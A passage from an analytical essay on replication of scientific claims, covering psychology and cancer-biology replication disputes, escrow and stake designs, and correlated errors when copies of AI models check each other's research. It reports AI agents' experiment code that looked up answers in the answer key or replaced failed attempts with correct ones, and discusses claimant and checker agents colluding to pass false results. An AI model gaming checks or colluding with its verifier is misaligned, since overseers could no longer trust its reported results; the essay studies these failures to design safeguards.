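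If every paper in the training set is sound, a figure that matches the paper's is decent evidence of competent work. But an agent that confirms every claim also does very well on such a set, and its training has not prepared it for a false one. A developer could alter some papers so that their claims are false, and reward the agent for the right verdict instead of a matching figure. If half the claims are false, an agent that always confirms is right only half the time.

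An escrow could test human replicators in the same way, by mixing in a few claims already known to be true or false. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and replicators have a strong incentive to learn the difference.

### What the original authors know

Replicators often need help from the claimant, who knows things that the paper leaves out but also gains if the replication succeeds. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes the Reproducibility Project in psychology, the best-known large-scale attempt to work with original authors. Volunteer teams replicated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three journals. The teams chose their studies from a small pool at a time, which limited cherry-picking, and usually repeated the last experiment in each article. They asked the original authors for materials and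 for comments on the protocol, then registered it publicly before running the study. If the original authors wanted a different effect tested, the teams normally deferred to them.

The project rewarded its 270 contributors for attempting replications by making them authors of the final paper whatever they found. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, so their judgments were no harsher than the significance test.

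Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, replied that many of the replications were too unlike the originals to count. In one original study, researchers asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. In another, researchers mailed charity appeals to Koreans, while the replicators sent 771,408 emails around the world and got almost no response. Before the data came in, the replicators had asked the original authors whether they endorsed each protocol, and 69% did. Replications with endorsed protocols succeeded 59.7% of the time, and the others 15.4%.

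That gap could mean that authors know when a replication will go wrong, but it could also mean that they know when their own finding is weak. Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, suggest that authors with less confidence in a result were less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. They add that 18 authors in the unendorsed group never replied and only 11 raised concerns. The original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six departures that Gilbert and colleagues criticized, and a fourth was in a study that replicated successfully.

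The two sides also disagreed about the role of chance. Gilbert and colleagues used data from an earlier project, in which 36 laboratories repeated the same 16 studies, to estimate how much replications of the same study differ because of chance and small differences in method. They concluded that about 34 of the 100 replications would have failed even if every original finding were true. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that this kind of variation makes some effects larger and others smaller, whereas 83% of the 100 replications found a smaller effect than the original. This is a good objection unless poor replications systematically weaken the effect.

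The replicators' own ratings could not settle how faithful the copies were. Anderson and colleagues cite these ratings as evidence, since studies rated as closer to the original were hardly any more likely to replicate. Gilbert, King and colleagues object in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment* that replicators were rating their own work. The team that ran the honeymoon replication had rated it "extremely similar" to the original. Another team showed students in Amsterdam a video of Stanford students discussing Stanford's admissions policy, in English, and rated this "virtually identical" to showing it at Stanford. An escrow shouldn't let either party certify that a replication was faithful, because replicators can overrate their own work and claimants who expect to fail can withhold their endorsement.

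### Two experiments on expert advice

*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes an experiment that tested whether advice from a study's original authors helps others replicate it. Twenty-one American laboratories, with more than 2,200 participants, tried to replicate a 1994 study which found that Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for a pro-American essay writer over an anti-American one. A randomly chosen half of the laboratories designed their own replication from the published paper and could not consult experts. The rest followed a procedure based on long exchanges with several of the original authors, including informal tips.

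Neither group found the effect, so the experiment could not show whether advice helps detect a real one. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Klein and colleagues had consulted the original authors but had not secured their agreement that the test was fair. They collected the data around the 2016 presidential election, and at least one original author had said beforehand that they would not run the study then.

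The argument then moved to the analysis. Three critics, including one of the authors of the 1994 study, found a significant effect when they kept only laboratories with at least 40 participants per condition. They said that the project's registered plan required this. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data under 45 different combinations of exclusion rules, and most of the results favoured no effect. A verdict rule would need to state which laboratories and participants count, in words that both sides read the same way. (A related claim has since done better. Rife (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, presents results from 22 laboratories confirming that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind, but that is not the effect on patriotism.)

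Many Labs 5 followed a suggestion from Anderson and colleagues to repair the protocols that the original authors had not endorsed and run them again. The project covered ten of these studies, according to the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications* (2020), including the honeymoon study, the Stanford video and three other examples that Gilbert and colleagues had given. The replicators revised each protocol on expert advice, and it went through peer review at a journal until an editor accepted it. Several laboratories then ran both the old and the revised versions. The typical study had about 1,280 participants in total, compared with 76 in the original.

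The revisions made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, far below the 0.37 in the original studies. Even when the original results were pooled with all the replications, only four of the ten effects were significant, and three of those only weakly.

This is the best evidence against the idea that bad copying explains most of the failures, but it has limits. The Center for Open Science had also led the 2015 project, so it was testing criticism of its own work, although outside reviewers approved the new protocols before anyone saw the results. Most of the ten effects had also failed to replicate once before, and if those effects do not exist, expert advice could not have made them replicate. Hans IJzerman, one of the project's researchers, suggested a better test, which would use difficult experiments on effects already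 known to be real.

### When nobody can proceed without the author

Psychology experiments are often fairly easy to rebuild from a paper, but the Reproducibility Project in cancer biology had a much harder time. It set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012, and completed 50, from 23 of the papers. None of the 193 came with a full protocol, and for 70% the replicators had to ask for key reagents, the chemicals and biological materials used. The original authors were very helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no help or did not reply for 32%. In the completed replications, the effects were on average 85% smaller than the original ones.

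An author in that project lost little by staying silent. An escrow could make silence costly, but only with the right rule for stalled replications. If the contract returns the stake when a replication never starts, a claimant with a shaky result does best to ignore the replicator's emails. If it counts every stalled replication as a failure, honest claimants lose money when a supplier stops making a reagent. The escrow could instead require claimants to submit a full protocol and a supply of any unusual materials with the claim. Some knowledge would still be missing, because skilled experimenters don't always know which of their habits matter.

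### Can replicators manufacture failures?

The evidence so far mostly concerns honest mistakes by replicators. Bryan and colleagues think there is also a problem of motive, which they call "null hacking". A replicator who wants the replication to fail can choose a setting where the effect is likely to be weak, or an analysis that makes it hard to detect.

Their example is a dispute in their own field. In 2011, Bryan and other researchers reported that people were more likely to vote after answering questions about "being a voter" than about "voting". They ran their experiments the day before and the morning of two high-profile elections. Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the test with over 14 times as many people and found no effect, but they did it before primary elections in August 2014, nearly half of which were uncontested. Bryan's team objected that few people would care about being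 a voter in such an election. Gerber's team replied that the difference in context was unlikely to explain the result, and later reported no effect in another replication around four higher-profile elections.

Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data from that replication, keeping only the people surveyed the day before the election, because some of those surveyed on election day had probably already voted. Many of the obvious ways to analyse this subset gave a significant effect. The researchers conclude that a large sample and identical questions are not enough to make a failed replication trustworthy.

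Claimants can use freedom in analysis to find an effect, just as replicators can use it to hide one. In this case the claimants, Bryan and colleagues, chose the subset after the results were in and used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. Gerber's team had surveyed people over four days. If the wording had no effect and a claimant could choose whichever day looked best, at least one day would reach significance about 19% of the time. Bryan and colleagues did have a reason for the day they chose, and they used two methods of analysis designed to limit arbitrary choices.

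Sceptics often reply that such explanations are excuses invented after a failure, and that original authors who blame the context should run the corrected study themselves. Many Labs 5 supports the sceptics, though it covers only ten studies. An escrow can avoid much of this argument by having both sides commit themselves before either knows the result.

### Agreeing the protocol before the data

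Some journals already reward replicators with publication, whatever they find. *Registered Reports* introduces a special issue of *Social Psychology* with 15 replication articles. The journal reviewed and accepted each proposal before data collection and agreed to publish the results whether or not they were significant. As with a fee per attempt, the replicator is rewarded for doing the agreed work, but reviewers check the quality of the plan first.

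Bryan and colleagues warn that even in a plan agreed in advance, a replicator can register choices that predictably hide an effect, such as an unnecessarily strict significance threshold or a large set of overlapping control variables. The claimant is the person most likely to notice such choices, so the escrow should ask for the claimant's comments before the protocol is final.

The claimant should not have a veto, though, because anyone with a weak finding could then reject every protocol or add conditions until nobody could afford the test. A neutral editor could take objections until a fixed deadline and decide which to accept. If the claimant says an effect appears only on the day before a prominent election, the replicator can test it then, but the escrow should pay only for that narrower claim. The remaining difficulty is finding an editor who knows the field well and has no friends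 or rivals in it.

### Safeguards against collusion

An agreed protocol does not stop a claimant from bribing the replicator. Tomašev and colleagues worry that the AI agent making a claim and the agent checking it could agree to pass a false result and split the escrowed money. They propose assigning replicators at random, keeping them blind, having them commit to their verdicts in secret, and seizing the stakes of any who collude.

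Tomašev and colleagues suggest assigning replicators at random by cryptographic sortition, a lottery that anyone can verify and nobody can rig. If 10% of replicators would take a bribe, a claimant assigned one replicator has a 10% chance of drawing one who would. If three replicators decide by majority, the chance that at least two would take a bribe falls to 2.8%. These figures hold only if the replicators are independent, but one operator could register hundreds of AI replicators under different names. Tomašev and colleagues call for institutions to check identities strictly, but accept that the problem of giving AI agents a lasting identity is unsolved. Random assignment also makes it harder to match studies with people who know how to run them, which the Reproducibility Project in psychology tried to do.

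Blinding means that the replicator does not know who made the claim or what other replicators are doing. This would remove the social pressure in Bouyamourn's model. But it conflicts with the rest of the DeepMind scheme, in which the claimant publishes the finding before anyone checks it, so a replicator could look up who made it. Blinding also makes it harder to ask the author for help. An intermediary could pass on questions and answers without names, but in a small field the method alone often identifies the laboratory.

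A commit-and-reveal scheme stops replicators from copying each other's verdicts. It could work like this:

1. Each replicator combines their verdict with a long random number and publishes a hash of the two, which is a short code that anyone can calculate from the original text but nobody can work backwards from.
2. When all the replicators have done this, they publish their verdicts and random numbers.
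3. Anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that no replicator changed their verdict.

Without the random number, an outsider could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. The scheme does not stop replicators from agreeing on a verdict beforehand or reporting one without running the experiment.

Tomašev and colleagues would punish collusion by seizing the agent's stake, damaging its reputation and revoking its permissions. They expect these measures together to make collusion very unlikely, but they give no figure for the stake, which might have to be large. If a bribe is worth 50 dollars and one colluder in ten is caught, refusing is the better choice only if the replicator stands to lose more than 450 dollars. Smaller laboratories may be unable to put up that much for every claim they check. Collusion also can't be identified from the verdicts alone, because two replicators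 who ran the experiment properly will often agree. The escrow would need to inspect their records or pay for another replication.

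## Replication by copies of the same AI system

Two AI replicators can make the same mistake without colluding, because they may be copies of the same model. A company can have a second copy of its AI system check a result on the day the first copy produces it. But both copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, so the second may repeat the first copy's mistakes. This tendency to be wrong about the same claims, called correlated error, also affects models from different companies, because they are trained on much of the same text.

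### What a copy can do independently

Suppose an AI research agent reports that method A beats method B, and a copy of the agent checks the claim. The check can be independent in some respects and not in others:

- The data and seeds are independent if the copy trains both methods again with new seeds and scores them on new images.
- The method is independent if the copy writes its own code and makes its own choices about tuning and analysis.
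- The judgement is independent if the copy has its own view of what a fair test is and what could have gone wrong.

A copy of the AI system that made a claim can test it with new data and seeds as well as any other replicator can, because the luck in a training run does not depend on who starts it. If the claimant reported the best of 20 seeds, the copy's new runs will reveal that the result was lucky.

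Copies also vary their methods to some extent. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis chose different but defensible variables, regression methods and ways of calculating standard errors. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that AI analysts' conclusions differ about as much as those of human teams, and can shift when the model or the persona in the prompt changes. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even repeated runs of one model with the same settings can produce different analyses.

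Different code can contain the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and obtained 48 working programs. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same error in geometry. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This error appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in different programming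 languages.

The misplaced decimal point in the earlier example was a slip, and a copy that rewrote the code would probably avoid it. The geometry error was a misunderstanding, which a copy is likely to repeat.

Judgement is the hardest part of a replication to make independent. If the claimant trained method A for twice as long as method B and didn't recognise that the comparison was unfair, a copy may not recognise it either.

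### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two checkers each pass a false claim with probability α, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both pass the false claim is

α² + ρα(1 − α)

Two checkers with α at 5% both pass 0.25% of false claims if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both pass about 2.6%, ten times as many.

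The stake an escrow requires depends on how often a false claim that has already fooled the claimant will also fool the replicator. That chance is α + ρ(1 − α), which rises from 5% for an independent replicator to 52.5% at a correlation (ρ) of 0.5. As a result, the smallest stake that makes a false claim unprofitable rises from about 5% of the reward to 110%.

The compound example produced 80 true and 45 false findings. The errors might come from a badly designed test that the replicator is also inclined to use, rather than from luck. In that case, with a correlation of 0.5 for both true and false claims, 72 of the true findings and about 24 of the false ones would pass replication. The false discovery rate would fall only to about 25%, compared with about 3% for an independent replicator.

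Adding more copies does little to help. The average verdict of n checkers is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth about 1.8 independent checkers, and no number of copies is worth more than two.

The chance that all ten copies are wrong depends on why their errors coincide, so the formula does not give it directly. Suppose half of each copy's errors come from a blind spot that all the copies share and the rest are independent slips, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Ten copies that all have to agree will still pass about 2.5% of false claims, because the blind spot affects them all. One copy and one independent checker who both have to agree will pass only 0.25%.

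The formula also averages over all cases. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that the formula can therefore undervalue a checker that helps mostly in a few close cases.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly measured correlated error on exam-style questions and simple judgements, because these have known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when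 they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so only agreement above that level is evidence of similarity. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. When grading answers, models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate when the questions were multiple choice (51% against 41%).

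Two papers convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had models decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from the other or contradicts it, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two AI responses.

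| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's AI judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The panel was no more accurate than its best member. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them to 0.46.

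A replicator's accuracy matters as well as its independence. By majority vote, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time and the mixed panel of eleven 91.5%, although the mixed panel was equivalent to a larger number of independent judges. A strong replicator with correlated errors can still be better than a weak one with independent errors.

These are mostly comparisons of different models. The closest Hossain and colleagues came to comparing copies was with two judges built from one model, differing only in the seed used for their final training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The errors of exact copies may be more correlated still. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) had AI systems look for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, and running the same model again found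 no errors that it had missed before. A correlation of 0.5 between copies may therefore be optimistic, at least for reading papers.

Models from different companies also tend to produce similar ideas. For *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (May 2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies 50 materials science papers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, hardly lower than the 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. The effective number of distinct ideas in ten hypotheses was 2.9 when they all came from one model and only 3.6 when they came from ten models. Results for 52 biology papers were similar.

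A replicator has to think of other explanations for a result as well as check the proposed one. If the claimant overlooked training time, a model from another company may overlook it too. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) used ratings from 6,749 scientists and found a wider range of ideas among models that reason before answering. But without prompting, no model suggested that an effect might not exist, which is the possibility a replicator most needs to keep in mind.

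### The Society of AI Scientists

The largest trial of AI agents checking one another's research is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released on 19 November 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. They wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open language models, and exchanged about 9,500 messages. People chose the topics and supplied the computers and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so many of the checks came from copies or close relatives of the agent that made the claim.

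The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

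These audits reproduced results from saved output, so they could expose a misreported number but not a faulty experiment. One agent withdrew a paper after discovering that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. An audit of the saved files would have confirmed the 91.7% figure.

That agent had checked its paper because of a warning from the editor of a journal that one laboratory's agents had founded. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its referees normally read only the text. When they were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead, and within 15 minutes had found a serious fault in each:

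- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Text-only referees did much worse in a direct test. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts were broken, an objection would raise the chance that a draft was broken only from 50% to 52%. The editor wrote that the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". All 21 text-only judges that the researchers tried also failed a basic test with scrambled text.

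Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Seventy-seven of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' suspicions were often right, but finding out which ones were right required running the code.

Running code did not ensure that results were interpreted correctly. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. In the earlier comparison with five runs of each method and 26% power, a replicator that made this mistake would wrongly fail a true claim about three times in four, and a second copy that made the same mistake would confirm the verdict. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries, and once plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse"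 in a model's ability to improve itself.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous but less novel than that of humans. Two Gemini models that read only the text gave the rigour scores, and the study itself gives reason to distrust this kind of judge. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. The other 34 did not differ significantly from human authors. This is weak but encouraging evidence that organised replication by agents improves their papers.

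### Using a different model

The most obvious remedy is to choose a replicator from another model family. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that MoltJournal, an experimental server where AI agents publish and review papers, draws its review panels from different families where possible.

Litvak and Kohli seem to disagree about how much it helps to combine different AI models. Litvak's best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the general-purpose models together caught 91. Kohli found that using different model families added little, and that the most strongly correlated pairs of judges came from different companies. The results probably differ because Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, while Kohli counted votes, so one correct vote would lose to eight wrong ones.

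Under an escrow, replicators should therefore have to submit evidence that someone else can test, such as a line of code or a script, along with a verdict. Checking that evidence could still take a lot of work, because the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and Litvak did not measure false alarms.

Voting still has some value. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst groups failed 419 times per million, because a majority is wrong whenever two of the three programs share a bug.

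Adding replicators may not help when their verdict is used to train a model. Some training methods have a model attempt the same problem several times and reinforce whatever the better attempts did. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a single automatic checker's errors tend to cluster within a group of attempts at the same problem, and that a vote among several checkers does not address this. Part of the clustering may reflect differences in problem difficulty.

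### Withholding the claimant's reasoning and code

A replicator that reads the claimant's argument may adopt its assumptions. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks, some of which were impossible because data were missing. Giving the agents the original paper modestly improved their performance but biased them on the impossible tasks. Subtle changes in the prompt's wording could also push agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the claim.

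Withholding the code makes results harder to reproduce, though. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), the same two agents matched the exact numbers in one published table about 100% of the time when they had the original code. Without it, Claude Code did so at most 1% of the time and Codex at most 40%, although both could usually reach the study's main conclusions from its methods section. *RECLAIM* (2026) likewise found that agents reproduced far fewer machine learning results when no code was available, and *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that whole tables and papers in social science remained difficult to reproduce.

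An escrow could get most of both benefits by releasing the material in stages:

1. The replicator receives the claim, the data and a description of the method, but not the claimant's code, results or reasoning.
2. It writes its own code, runs the experiment and submits a result that it cannot change later.
3. It then receives the claimant's code and looks for the cause of any disagreement.

A disagreement in step 3 often shows where the fault is. If both versions agree, the replicator has ruled out most slips. But withholding material from a copy cannot remove assumptions that come from shared training, so the copy might still make the geometry error in step 2.

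### Planting false claims

The escrow can measure an AI replicator's error rate by secretly mixing in known false claims, as it could with human replicators. If a replicator passes 5 of 100 planted claims, its true rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. If it catches every one of 59 planted claims, the escrow can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

Measuring the correlation between two replicators' errors takes many planted false claims. Suppose each replicator passes 5% of false claims. Among 100 planted claims, the expected number that fool both is 0.25 if their errors are independent and 2.6 if the correlation is 0.5, so chance could easily obscure the difference. With 1,000 planted claims, the expected numbers are 2.5 and 26. Hossain and colleagues suggest about 100 trusted examples, but most of their judges had error rates well above 5%.

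Planted errors can also show what kind of fault a checker misses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They also tested the reviewers on clean copies. The choice of model mattered most. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Being able to run code helped reviewers find numerical errors. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of these from the text alone and 91% with tools. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the clean copies.

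The result depends on which errors the test includes. All seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A test with only wrong numbers would not have revealed this weakness. When an AI system plants the errors, as in Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark, it may be unable to think of errors that it and its copies cannot detect, so a copy could pass the test and still have the blind spot. Adding old claims that people have since refuted would also help, as long as the replicator did not learn about the refutations in training.

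### Human spot checks

People share blind spots too, as the 1986 programmers did, but probably fewer than AI models do. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth about four to six independent judges, roughly twice as many as nine models are worth. People's errors are also more likely to differ from the models' errors, so even a few human checks are valuable.

In the compound example with correlated errors, 24 of the 96 findings that pass are false. If people recheck ten of the 96 at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false finding. If they recognise the error, the escrow would learn of the problem, but most of the false findings would not have been rechecked. The escrow would then have to suspend payments and send that replicator's other verdicts to a different checker.

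### Where a copy is enough

A copy is a good replicator when something other than its own judgement determines the result. If it recalculates an average and gets a different number, anyone can repeat the calculation. If it reruns the code and the program crashes, the crash does not depend on which model ran it. A copy that finds a fault it can demonstrate is therefore as useful as an independent checker who finds the same fault. A pass from a copy is weaker evidence, because the copy may have overlooked the same fault as the claimant.

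Formal proofs are the clearest case for allowing replication by copies, because a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step by fixed rules. The claimant's own model can write the proof and a copy can submit it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Torres gives an example from November 2026, when OpenAI published a theorem about the fastest possible way to multiply matrices. The paper's theorem covers calculations that use division, but the Lean version covers only those without it. A scheme that rewarded any proof Lean accepts would have rewarded the broader claim even though Lean had checked only the narrower one.

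Copies are also suitable for repeating an experiment with new seeds or new data, if the contract already fixes the tuning budget, the number of runs and the verdict rule. They are a poor choice for deciding whether the comparison was fair, whether the paper leaves out something important, or what a null result means. Making one copy a critic helps only partly. Torres describes a team in a protein design competition that gave one agent the job of reviewing the others' work. The review caught some mistakes but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions.

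## Choosing which claims to replicate

Even good replicators will have time to check only a small share of claims, so a scheme has to choose which ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that AI agents have made new hypotheses abundant and relatively cheap, while the experiments that test them remain slow and expensive. Money for replication was already scarce. *Deciding what to replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Dutch science funder NWO, which set aside 3 million euros for replication grants in 2016. NWO could fund only about 10% of the proposals it received each year, although reviewers rated many of them highly.

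Replicators have mostly chosen for themselves which studies to repeat. Isager and colleagues describe a review of 85 replication reports, 68 of which explained why the replicators had picked the original study. Of these, 52 mentioned the importance of the topic, 51 doubt about the finding, 16 the replicators' own research interests, and 4 low cost or feasibility.

### What a check is worth

A simple rule ranks claims by the loss that a check should prevent for each unit of cost:

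priority = (chance the claim is false × loss if others rely on it × chance the check finds the error) / cost of the check

Suppose claim A is 10% likely to be false, people who rely on it would lose 1,000 units if it were, and a check costs 10. Claim B is 50% likely to be false, has 50 units riding on it and costs 2 to check. If a check finds 95% of errors, the priorities are:

- Claim A: 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.95 / 10 = 9.5
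- Claim B: 0.50 × 50 × 0.95 / 2 ≈ 11.9

B ranks above A, although 20 times as much depends on A. The ratio is a good guide when there are many claims to choose from. With a budget of 10, checking five claims like B would save about 119 units, compared with 95 for checking A. But if A and B were the only two claims, it would be better to check A, because checking B would save only about 24.

The rule also assumes that people stop relying on a claim when it fails a check, and that they are right to. That is reasonable if the check finds a fault anyone can confirm, such as a misplaced decimal point, but less so if the check is a noisy experiment. If a replication has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, claim A is still about 65% likely to be true after a failed replication. People who kept relying on it would gain nothing from the check, and people who abandoned it would more often lose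 a true claim than escape a false one. Claim B would be only 17% likely to be true after a failure, so one replication could be enough to decide whether to rely on it.

### Replication value

Isager and colleagues propose a similar measure, which they call replication value. They multiply the value of knowing whether a claim is true (V) by how uncertain people are about it before the replication (U). If a replication removed all the uncertainty, the gain in usefulness would be

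V × (1 − 0) − V × (1 − U) = V × U

No replication removes all the uncertainty about a claim, so the formula overstates the gain. Isager and colleagues therefore use it only to rank claims. They also recommend choosing the study that adds the most knowledge per dollar.

Isager and colleagues' approach differs from the priority rule mainly in how it treats claims that are probably false. Their measure of uncertainty is highest when a claim is 50% likely to be true and falls to zero as people become sure either way. One of their example formulas is U = 1 − 2|0.5 − P|, where P is a forecast of the chance that the claim will replicate. A claim that is 90% likely to be false gets the same low score as one that is 10% likely to be false, whereas the priority rule scores the first nine times as high as the second. The two approaches agree better if the loss in the priority rule counts only people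 who still rely on the claim, since few people build on a claim they expect to be wrong. If P is the chance that the claim is true, A scores 20 per unit of cost and B scores 25, so B again comes first.

In *When and Why to Replicate*, Field, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2019) also argue against choosing studies at random. They use Bayes factors to find the claims with the most ambiguous evidence, then judge by hand which of those matter most to theory. A p-value would be a poor substitute because a high one can mean either ambiguous evidence or strong evidence of no effect. The Bayes factor doesn't measure a claim's importance, so only the second step accounts for it. Other proposals pick the most cited papers, even if their findings are already well established.

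Five years after the general model, Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, offered a formula that needs only numbers that are easy to look up:

replication value = citations / (age in years + 1) × 1 / √(sample size)

A four-year-old paper with 50 citations and 100 participants scores 50/5 × 1/10 = 1. Psychology studies chosen for replication had a median score of 1.01, compared with 0.22 for 4,071 other studies. This suggests that the formula roughly matches how replicators already choose, but it doesn't show that they choose well. Isager and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and do not recommend using the formula without further testing.

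Citations are the weaker half of the formula. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study* notes that people may cite a paper as a bad example. In *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, Bekkers would rank claims by their effect on society, how severely the original study tested them and how much a replication would reveal. The problem is more basic for an escrow, because a new claim has no citations and so scores zero whatever its sample size. The escrow would need some forecast of who will use the result, based on evidence such as early licensing deals.

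Scores like these are also easy to manipulate. Isager and colleagues worry that replicators will inflate a study's score to win funding, for example by linking to it from blogs. Claimants in an escrow would try to make their work look important if only checked claims earned money. If unchecked claims also earned money, a claimant with a shaky result would try to make it look trivial so that nobody checks it.

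### How much replication a field needs

In McElreath and Smaldino's 2015 model, each researcher either tests a new hypothesis or repeats a study of a randomly chosen published one. Every hypothesis has a tally, the number of published positive findings minus the number of published negative ones. In a favourable case, with the same base rate and error rates as the compound example, most hypotheses with a tally of two are true, so one successful replication of a positive finding is enough. If true hypotheses are rare, power is 60%, the false positive rate is 10% and many results go unpublished, the tally has to reach five or more before most hypotheses with that tally are true.

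One successful replication may therefore be far too little evidence in some fields. If one hypothesis in 1,000 is true and both studies have the harsher error rates, more than 96% of the claims that pass a single replication are false.

When a larger share of research went to replication, more claims reached high tallies, but a claim with a given tally, such as three, was about as likely to be true as before. This implies that a bigger escrow budget would pay more claimants without making each payment more likely to go to a true claim. To make that more likely, the escrow would have to require more or better replications per claim, or claimants would have to test better hypotheses.

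McElreath and Smaldino also tried aiming half of all replications at claims with particular tallies, such as those with only a little support. More true hypotheses then reached high tallies, but the share of true ones at each tally hardly changed. Targeting worked less well when the targeted tallies covered most of the literature. The model has no stakes or costs, so these results do not test the priority rule, but they suggest that careful selection mainly saves time.

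### Claims that nobody selects

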